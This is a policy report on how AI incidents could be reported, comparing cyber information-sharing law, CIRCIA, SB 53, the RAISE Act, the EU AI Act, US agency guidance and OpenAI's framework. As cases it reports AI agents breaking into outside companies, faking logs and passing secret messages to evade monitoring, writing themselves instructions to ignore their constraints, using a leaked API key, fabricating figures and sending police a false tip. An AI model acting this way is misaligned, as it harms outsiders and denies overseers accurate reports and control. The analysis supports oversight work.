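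On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would extend the act to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Senate leaders wanted a larger package that included defence and farm bills, but they hadn't reached agreement on it (Inquisitr, *House Republicans unveil stopgap to avert shutdown*, 2026). With three days left, the act could still lapse for a third time.

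Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to companies sharing indicators. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act to 2035. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators cited the threat from AI when they asked Congress for ten more years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He will support a long renewal only if it also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

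Paul is angry about CISA's efforts during the Biden administration to influence how platforms handled posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the agency with the act. Paul objects to officials coercing companies, but the law he has held up makes sharing voluntary. A body that receives sensitive reports can apparently lose political support because of its other work, and the companies that report to it then lose their protection. Paul will no longer chair the committee when Democrats take over the Senate next year, which may end the standoff.

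It is less clear how much harm the lapses have done. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for some security services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing. But Daniel thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

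Daniel is well placed to see what committed sharers do, but companies that never joined are harder to observe. The lapses were also short, and many companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections. Peters had proposed a bill to do so retroactively. The experience of 2025 and 2026 is therefore decent evidence that an established exchange can survive a few weeks without legal protection, but much weaker evidence that a new exchange, whose members don't yet trust one another, could start without it.

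New AI programmes already depend on the same law. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws that WaterISAC described, is voluntary and relies on the act's temporary protections, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

### CIPAC and candid conversation

Companies can share indicators more easily than they can tell competitors and officials where their own defences are weak. From 2006 they could discuss such weaknesses through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created to bring agencies together with operators of services such as power and water. Federal advisory groups normally have to hold open meetings and release their records. CIPAC was exempt, so participants had less reason to fear that their remarks would become public or cause antitrust trouble, according to *Cyber information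 sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD).

The department abolished CIPAC in March 2025, along with other advisory councils. According to FDD, oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings, and they cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), took 15 months to arrive. It has councils for individual sectors, for threats that cross sectors, for industries that don't fit the usual categories and for regions. It has an initial life of two years, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. But its founding document leaves out the legal protections that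 participants valued most in CIPAC. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, believes the government must deal with the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

FDD campaigns for stronger cyber defences and Health-ISAC represents companies that want the protection, so neither is neutral. The oil and gas case is still more informative than a general warning, because the industry had specific findings ready and then held them back. Daniel saw little change when the protections for indicators lapsed, whereas people stopped talking when the protection for frank discussion ended. One industry and one observer aren't enough to settle the matter, but the difference makes sense because frank discussion reveals a company's own failings,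 while indicators mostly describe the attacker. A lab's account of how its agent escaped from a test is much closer to frank discussion.

### Compulsory reporting under CIRCIA

After years of relying on companies to share information voluntarily, Congress also made some reporting mandatory. Two attacks had shown how little the government knew. In the SolarWinds attack, spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. In the Colonial Pipeline attack, ransomware led a company to shut down a major fuel pipeline. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

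The Congressional Research Service regards CIRCIA, which covers incident reporting, as a complement to the 2015 act, which covers information sharing. Officials can use CIRCIA reports to work out how many companies an attacker has hit, which they can't learn from a voluntary feed.

CIRCIA compels companies to report but restricts what officials may do with the reports. It limits their use in regulatory action, according to the U.S. Code, so a hospital that has to report a break-in gets some assurance that the report won't become the basis for a fine. CISA must also remove the company's identity before sharing information with other infrastructure operators or the public. Prosecutors can still use a report to pursue crimes arising from the incident.

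Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the duties don't take effect until CISA issues a detailed final rule. CISA proposed the rule in 2024. Industry groups objected to its scope, and the administration postponed the final version to May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and later set a new target of September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its existing report form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques, according to Mascellino (2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

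CIRCIA adds to older reporting duties, which is part of the difficulty. According to AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a GAO panel heard that a utility may owe several federal agencies reports on the same incident, each with its own deadline and definitions. Staff then have to fill in several forms while they are trying to restore power.

More than four years have passed since Congress decided to make reporting compulsory. If a rule for AI took as long, the models in use by then would be several generations newer than the ones its drafters had in mind.

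### What carries over to AI

Indicators work as well as they do because they are small, standard and quick to check. A company that receives a suspicious address can search its logs for that address in seconds. If the address turns out to be harmless after the company blocks it, the company can unblock it with little harm done. The company doesn't need to trust the sender or know who it is.

Some AI incidents leave behind this kind of information. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's investigation found a network address at OpenAI. If Hugging Face had immediately put that address into a feed, other companies could have checked whether the same agents had visited them. OpenAI might also have recognised the address sooner if it had been a member. Philadelphia's false murder tip presumably came from a network address too, and other police departments could have searched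 their spam folders for it. Cybersecurity channels can carry this information with little change, at least for the part of an incident that looks like an ordinary attack.

An account of why a model did something is hard for other labs to check. Suppose a lab reports that an agent got around its restrictions during a test. To judge whether their own models might do the same, the other labs would need to know which model it was, what instructions and tools it had, and what it did over perhaps thousands of steps. They can't rerun the test if the lab hasn't released the model. Even the lab may get a different result the second time, because models don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. The details others would need to check the account are also likely to be the ones the lab most wants to keep secret.

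Many misuse cases contain both information that can be shared automatically and information that people need to explain and interpret. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses this case to argue for more sharing between labs and government. The addresses the group used could go into a feed the same day. How the group manipulated the model would need a careful written explanation, and someone at each of the other labs would have to read it and try the method on their own models. This work is closer to that of an ISAC's analysts than to the automated sharing AIS provides.

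Reports from leading AI labs would also be harder to anonymize, because there are so few of these labs. When CISA removes a hospital's name from a report, thousands of other hospitals could have written it. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and a report that mentions a model's unusual abilities may identify its maker to anyone in the field. On the other hand, six companies can agree on a format more easily than 300, and each will notice if another never contributes. Their exchange would still be at least as vulnerable to a departure as AIS, which lost almost all of its volume when one participant left.

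AIS also shows that the number of items shared is a poor measure of success. An AI exchange could report many shared items even if one lab supplied nearly all of them and nobody used any. It would be more useful to ask each recipient whether a warning had led it to find something in its own records. OpenAI's public announcement in July did well by that measure, because it led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins.

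## Deciding which AI events must be reported

Industry groups objected to the scope of CIRCIA's draft rule, and setting the scope of an AI reporting rule poses the same problem. Each rule needs a trigger, a test that an event must meet before a company has to report it, but there is no agreed trigger for AI. The Future Society (2026), a think tank, concluded from a roundtable in Athens that definitions of AI incidents are "inconsistent and unclear". It also found disagreement over whether incident management should be precautionary or only react to harm.

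California and the European Union already have binding rules on which AI events must be reported, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Three US agencies and OpenAI have published voluntary definitions of a reportable event. The same event can count under one of these rules or definitions but not another.

### How a trigger is built

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent also deletes the backups. Whether the company has to report this depends on four things.

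When an AI agent appears to have deleted files without being told to, whether the company must report it depends partly on which types of event the rule covers. A rule that covers only attacks wouldn't apply, because nobody attacked anything, but a rule about agents exceeding their instructions would. Severity also matters, since the deletion might delay a small firm's work by an afternoon or leave a hospital without its records. The company may also be unsure what happened, because an employee could have deleted the files by mistake. Some rules apply as soon as the company has a reasonable suspicion, while others let it wait for proof. Coverage may also depend on whether the agent is a product that customers pay for, a tool that only the lab's own staff use, or a model still in training, since many rules don't cover all three.

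*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests escalating certain types of event immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include help with biological or nuclear weapons, a developer losing control of a model, and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Other events would be rated on a five-level severity scale, either individually or together with related events.

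Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares deciding which AI events must be reported to a company defining what counts as a cyberattack. If the definition is too narrow, the company misses attacks, and if it is too wide, its security team wastes time on trivial events. If it is too complicated, attackers can do more damage while staff work out whether the event counts.

A reporting trigger can be how dangerous a model is, rather than a specific event. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, but it did find a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic's "ASL-2" standard, a baseline set of safeguards. Officials notified this way would learn that a model has become more dangerous, but not what it has done.

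### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The statute lists four types:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
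- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

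The first three types all require actual harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), late amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". So if a foreign spy stole a lab's best model, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This seems clearly right for the three types that require harm, because nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars.

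The fourth type is harder to rule out. In late August the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Mission Local says the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack.

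It is still debatable whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. But Snow testified before METR published its findings. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company, but that statement doesn't address the deception.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The high threshold makes this hard to judge, because a lab that files no reports may have had no qualifying incidents or may have ignored the law.

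State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener has an interest in defending that bill, but its wording gives him some support. It would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of mass harm, even if no harm followed. Newsom's office told Mission Local that lawmakers had designed SB 53 so the state could update it as threats changed.

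OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the request to the Hugging Face breach.

### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, had a reporting trigger much closer to SB 1047's. An incident was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted in the San Francisco Public Press). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of weapon or crime. The types of incident included a model acting without a user's request, a model's theft or escape, a critical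 failure of its controls and its unauthorised use.

Under this wording, a lab might have to report the theft of its weights before anyone had used them. A spokesperson for State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that the wording could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". Under the 2025 text, a developer's duty to report began once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

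The word "demonstrable" makes this trigger hard to apply. If an agent breaks into one company, a lab's lawyers could argue that the break-in shows only that the company had weak security, and does not demonstrate a higher risk of a billion-dollar attack. The lab would make this judgement first, and it has reasons to decide in its own favour.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. If the amended law uses California's definition of an incident, it will also leave out most events that harm nobody. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it couldn't have required a report on any of the 2026 incidents. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice.

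### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

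The act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event can qualify whether the system malfunctioned, a criminal misused it or it acted on its own. The threshold is much lower than California's, because a single death counts whatever the type of event, and so does serious damage far below a billion dollars.

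The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, lists serious cybersecurity breaches in its reporting schedule, including a model copying its own weights out of the lab. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to report harm even if it is only reasonably likely that their model caused it.

It is less clear how far the duty covers models inside a lab. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's tests involved a research model that it never meant to release, so a lawyer could argue that the breach fell outside the act. Another could reply that the exemption exists to protect experiments and no longer applies once an agent is on another company's live servers.

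*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank GovAI in September 2026, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach. OpenAI's own updates in July had not mentioned a report to any government agency. The notification doesn't show whether the law required it, since a company may notify a regulator just to be safe.

### The US agencies' guidance

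The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the guidance especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The guidance therefore focuses on the stage before release, when most of the 2026 incidents happened.

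An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody. Under the agencies' wording, the limits that an agent breaks can be "explicit or implicit", so the operator doesn't have to have anticipated every forbidden action. An agent can have unstated limits just as a new employee does, such as not sending false evidence to the police.

The Hugging Face breach was both a control incident at OpenAI, whose agents caused it, and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, whose systems they entered. The visa applications were only a control incident, as Hoefer points out, because the model went from a practice form to a real one without hacking anything. A reporting rule limited to cybersecurity incidents would not have applied to the visa applications.

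The definition's weak point is its requirement that the agent's actions be "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work and recommend that each organisation set its own criteria for now, so two labs could follow the guidance in good faith and disagree about whether a stray web form is worth reporting. The guidance also covers near misses.

Since October the White House's Super Intelligence Force has also expected labs to disclose incidents. According to Hoefer, it is interested in a broader range of incidents than the agencies are, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards). The agencies wouldn't treat a jailbreak as a control incident, because someone is trying to make the model misbehave.

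### OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. Wheatley gives the definition of misalignment as cases where the goals or actions of AI systems diverge from human intentions and values. This definition includes conduct that harms nobody and happens only inside the lab.

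The framework covers events that happen before a model is released. The six cases that OpenAI published with it all involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). In one, a model in training was writing summaries of its work so that it could continue when it ran out of space. It added unauthorised instructions to them, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looking for earnings figures searched public code for leaked API keys, which work like passwords for online services. It found and used one but still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.

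Probably none of these cases met California's threshold, and none appears to have caused the harm that the EU's definition requires. Researchers can still learn a lot from them. A model that writes itself notes about ignoring its limits may do the same thing later, when it has access to something more important than a training exercise.

The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell what it has left out. It also covers only what models do, so it would exclude the theft of a model's weights, which would be a very serious incident but not misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the framework includes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. That process may be the framework's most useful part, since OpenAI's incident leaders had missed the significance of what their colleagues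 saw in May and June.

### Three incidents under five definitions

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face breach, the 20 visa applications and the false murder tip. For New York, it uses the 2025 wording as if that had been in force. The last row treats Anthropic as if it had adopted OpenAI's framework.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
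| California, SB 53 (binding) | **Not reportable**, according to state officials, because it caused no qualifying harm. The deception category is arguable. | **Not reportable.** They injured nobody, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. | **Not reportable**, for the same reasons. The model may also be too small for the law to cover. |
| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 wording | **Probably reportable.** Agents acted without a request, controls failed, and the agents showed they could hack a real company. | **Unclear, probably not.** The model acted without a request, but incomplete forms are weak evidence of a risk of mass harm. | **Probably not reportable.** One false tip is weak evidence of a risk of mass harm. |
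| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (binding act, voluntary code) | **Unclear.** The code mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, but the act exempts some testing. OpenAI notified EU authorities. | **Not reportable.** They caused no serious harm. | **Not reportable.** The tip never reached investigators and caused no serious harm. |
| NIST, NSA and CISA (voluntary) | **Reportable.** It was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. | **Reportable**, if the lab considers them significant. The model left the practice environment without instruction. | **Unclear.** Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and hadn't prohibited submitting forms. |
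| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | **Reportable.** The agents did what nobody intended. | **Reportable.** Anthropic intended the model to use a practice form. | **Reportable.** Nobody intended the model to lie to the police. |

No law in force clearly required a report on any of the three. The voluntary definitions cover nearly all of them, partly because a voluntary definition carries little risk for its author. Nobody can fine OpenAI for misreading its own framework, for example. Legislators have to be more careful because a vague word in a statute can lead to a penalty.

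The tip is the hardest case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks and carry them out, and hadn't forbidden it to submit forms, so in one sense it followed its instructions. But nobody told it to invent a witness to a murder. Counting implicit limits would probably make this a control incident, but the lab would then have to decide afterwards what it had implicitly forbidden.

California's size threshold could also exclude serious incidents involving small models. If Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, took less than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 wouldn't cover it even if its tip had led to someone's death. A threshold based on training compute makes some sense for mass-casualty risks, because larger models have tended to be more capable, but it makes less sense for agents that fill in forms, because a small model can submit a false report as easily as a large one.

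Anthropic told the State Department and the Philadelphia police about these incidents even though the law didn't require it to. Another lab might have kept them secret.

### Were these just badly secured tests?

One objection to all these definitions is that they treat ordinary carelessness as something new. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that faulty test environments caused the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the models didn't outsmart the labs. Thallam thinks the labs could have prevented the failures by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. This argument depends little on whether the newest models are as dangerous as their makers believe, because a test environment should be secure either way.

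The facts support much of this. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its contractor left a connection open, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and the practice visa form failed to load. An AI system would not have to be exceptionally capable to exploit any of these faults.

A report may need to cover the model's behaviour as well as the security failure. In Anthropic's worst break-in, Claude recognised that its target was a real organisation and carried on. Another model might have stopped at that point, even in the same environment with the same open connection. If a lab reports only the open connection, others learn to check their connections, but not that a model may go on attacking after it knows the target is real. That tendency matters more widely than the fault in the test, because the lab can fix the test in an afternoon,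 but the tendency may still be there when customers start using the model.

The agencies' guidance recommends good engineering practice and advises labs to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. It also lists an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as a possible control incident. An agent's uninstructed action can therefore still be a control incident, and not just a security fault, when an engineer's mistake made it possible.

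METR's findings are also hard to explain by poor security alone, because a weak barrier explains how OpenAI's agents got out but not why they faked their logs.

Thallam doesn't oppose reporting and suggests that Congress could plausibly create an incident reporting system, so the disagreement is mainly about what the reports should describe. A rule that required reports only for security failures would have covered the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins, but probably not the visa applications, since the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

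### Internal use, near misses and the flood of reports

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses. The case for covering internal use is much stronger than the case for covering near misses.

A rule that covered only released products would have missed almost all the 2026 incidents, even though the Hugging Face breach did more damage than many product failures. Labs also tend to have their most capable models in-house before anyone else can use them, sometimes with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 already requires developers to give the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. So the state hears about the risks a lab expects from its internal models, but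 it may not hear when one of those models breaks into another company.

The usual worry is that reporting rules would discourage internal tests, which produce misbehaviour by design. For example, a lab that wants to know whether a model will deceive its supervisors sets up situations that tempt it to. If every resulting deception counted as an incident, careful labs would file the most reports, and they might stop running the tests. SB 53's exemption for deception tests is a good solution, and legislators could extend it to other tests by exempting the behaviour that a test is designed to provoke, as long as it stays inside the test. OpenAI's agents were supposed to hack simulated targets, so that wouldn't be reportable, but hacking Hugging Face would be.

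It is harder to decide whether near misses must be reported. Hoefer argues for including them because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Van Steen et al. (2026) make a related point about cybersecurity, where organisations can also learn from attacks they prevented. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

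But trivial reports could bury the serious ones, which is the best argument for the Frontier Model Forum's preference for voluntary channels. Nobody has good figures on how many near misses a lab has, but the rates of actual incidents give some idea of how much the number could vary. Anthropic's July search found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. In AISI's hacking challenge, where agents were deliberately given internet access, 10 of 122 runs included actions against real people or organisations, or about one in 12. Blocked attempts might be far more common, and a lab that ran hundreds of thousands of tests could have thousands of them.

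The number of reports also depends on what counts as one report. AISI recorded 19 separate actions over four days and treated them as one incident, which was sensible because they had the same cause. Reporting each action separately would have meant filling in 19 forms during the investigation. OpenAI likewise published its 27 altered summaries as one case. Letting labs group events by cause would remove much of the repetition, but it would also let a lab hide a serious event in a list of minor ones.

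The reporting trigger determines who separates important events from trivial ones. With a narrow trigger, the lab does this before it reports anything, and the state never sees what the lab rejected. With a broad trigger, officials do it, and they need enough skilled staff. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incoming incident information among the early choices that will affect California's system for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, so they don't regard receiving too few reports as a good solution to a staff shortage.

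A legislature can set different reporting requirements for different kinds of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A law could require an individual report for each event that affects an outsider and a periodic summary of near misses. Officials could ask for details if, say, the number of blocked escapes suddenly doubled. This would be much less work than thousands of separate reports, but a quarterly summary might have reached officials too late to help Hugging Face.

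Another way to filter near misses is to check whether they undermine a claim the developer has made about its model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to write a "national security case" before deploying a model, explaining why the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in this document is an incident, whether or not it harms anyone. For example, a lab might claim that its agents can't reach the internet during hacking tests. If an agent does reach it, the lab has to report this even if the agent only downloads a weather forecast, because the claim was false. The lab doesn't have to report an attempt that the barrier blocks, since the claim still holds.

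By this test, OpenAI would have had something to report in May if it had written down such a claim. The proposal would need changes first. The document would be due before deployment, which is too late for a model that a lab is still testing or never plans to release. Labs would also write the claims themselves. A lab that wrote "we take reasonable steps to limit internet access" would almost never have to report anything, so someone outside the lab would have to reject claims that vague.

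A lab's specific claims are easier to apply than the agencies' definition of a near miss. Deciding whether an event created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk takes judgement, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert and judged that the test could continue. Recognising that an agent is on the internet, when the lab has written that it can't get there, takes much less judgement.

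## Choosing who receives reports and how quickly

In 2026, the labs mostly chose for themselves who received their reports. For example, OpenAI reported to the EU authorities, while Anthropic reported to the agencies its models had affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what they report.

The recipient determines what good a report can do. The Philadelphia police could delete a false tip, but they couldn't get other labs to search their transcripts for similar tips. A national agency might get labs to search, but it could also use the report against the lab that sent it.

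### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. The table lists the options for each and applies them to California's SB 53.

| Dimension | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it | Mainly accountability. The attorney general can seek fines from large developers that fail to report. |
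| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, their employees, governments | Developers and members of the public report to the Office of Emergency Services. |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
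| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential. The state knows which developer reported, but the public can't request the report. |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. |

In a safety incident, an AI system harms people outside it, while in a security incident, outsiders compromise the system. Rights incidents include violations of civil liberties. A "situation" is a hazard that is exposed to the outside world but has not yet caused an incident, such as an open internet connection on a computer where an agent is running.

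Most of the other choices depend on the policy goal. A system for learning from incidents needs candid reports, so it usually promises not to punish the people who send them, while a system for accountability needs names and evidence. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because companies stop volunteering information once they expect fines. They suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

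### Five kinds of recipient

| Recipient | What it can do with a report | Whom it may tell | Why a lab might distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Investigate, order changes, impose or seek fines | Courts, prosecutors, other agencies, sometimes the public | The report may become evidence against the lab. |
| Technical agency without enforcement powers | Try to reproduce the failure, test other models for it, write guidance | Other labs and the public, usually without names, and other officials unless a law prevents it | The agency may pass the report to someone who can punish the lab. |
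| Intelligence or defence body | Compare the report with secret intelligence, identify an attacker, disrupt the attack | People with security clearances and allied agencies | The lab may hear nothing back, and the same department may buy its models or help restrict them. |
| Industry centre | Compare members' accounts and warn the others quickly | Its members, and government on agreed terms | Competitors read the alerts. |
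| Neutral third party | Remove names, look for patterns, publish lessons | Anyone its founding agreement allows | It can't make anyone act, and a court might demand its files. |

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries, namely nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators generally run the mandatory systems. Voluntary systems meant for learning tend to be run by agencies that don't regulate the industry. Companies and their employees may trust these agencies more because the agencies can't punish them.

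Some evidence suggests that compulsory reports to officials with enforcement powers change how companies behave. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The laws may have made companies more careful. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when the thief had also stolen the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

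Regulators may be reluctant to hear bad news about their own decisions, such as the failure of a model they recently declared safe. Agencies without regulatory authority tend to face less of this pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates US transport accidents but doesn't regulate the industry. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and companies have a reason to cooperate because they get access to what the investigators learn.

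A trusted recipient isn't enough to make a reporting programme succeed. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, successfully collects confidential safety reports from aviation workers. It also runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, and some of those later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. The recipient was the same in both industries, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps what the companies expected to get in return.

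Wei and Heim doubt that AI labs would behave like airlines. The labs compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and they have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. The case studies are better evidence of which arrangements are possible than of their effects, because Wei and Heim selected the systems deliberately and the industries differ in much more than who receives the reports.

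### Emil Michael's reporting process

The US federal government is building its main channel for AI incident reports in the White House. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents, according to Hoefer. Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a vice chair of the task force.

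Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the process should give the government early warning of trouble at the labs. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so the process may depend on the labs' cooperation and the president's influence over them.

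The task force's tone has changed since then. In October it told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, which Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) called a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over them. In November it urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, and Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the labs. At the same meeting, the task force considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026) describes a later memo that gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats.

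In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the task force on dates for other safety measures. Among other things, they promised to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December. The dated commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) don't include incident reporting.

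A White House channel could get the State Department, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agencies to act on the same afternoon, which few other bodies could do. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, so its members can also find out whether intelligence agencies already know about an attacker.

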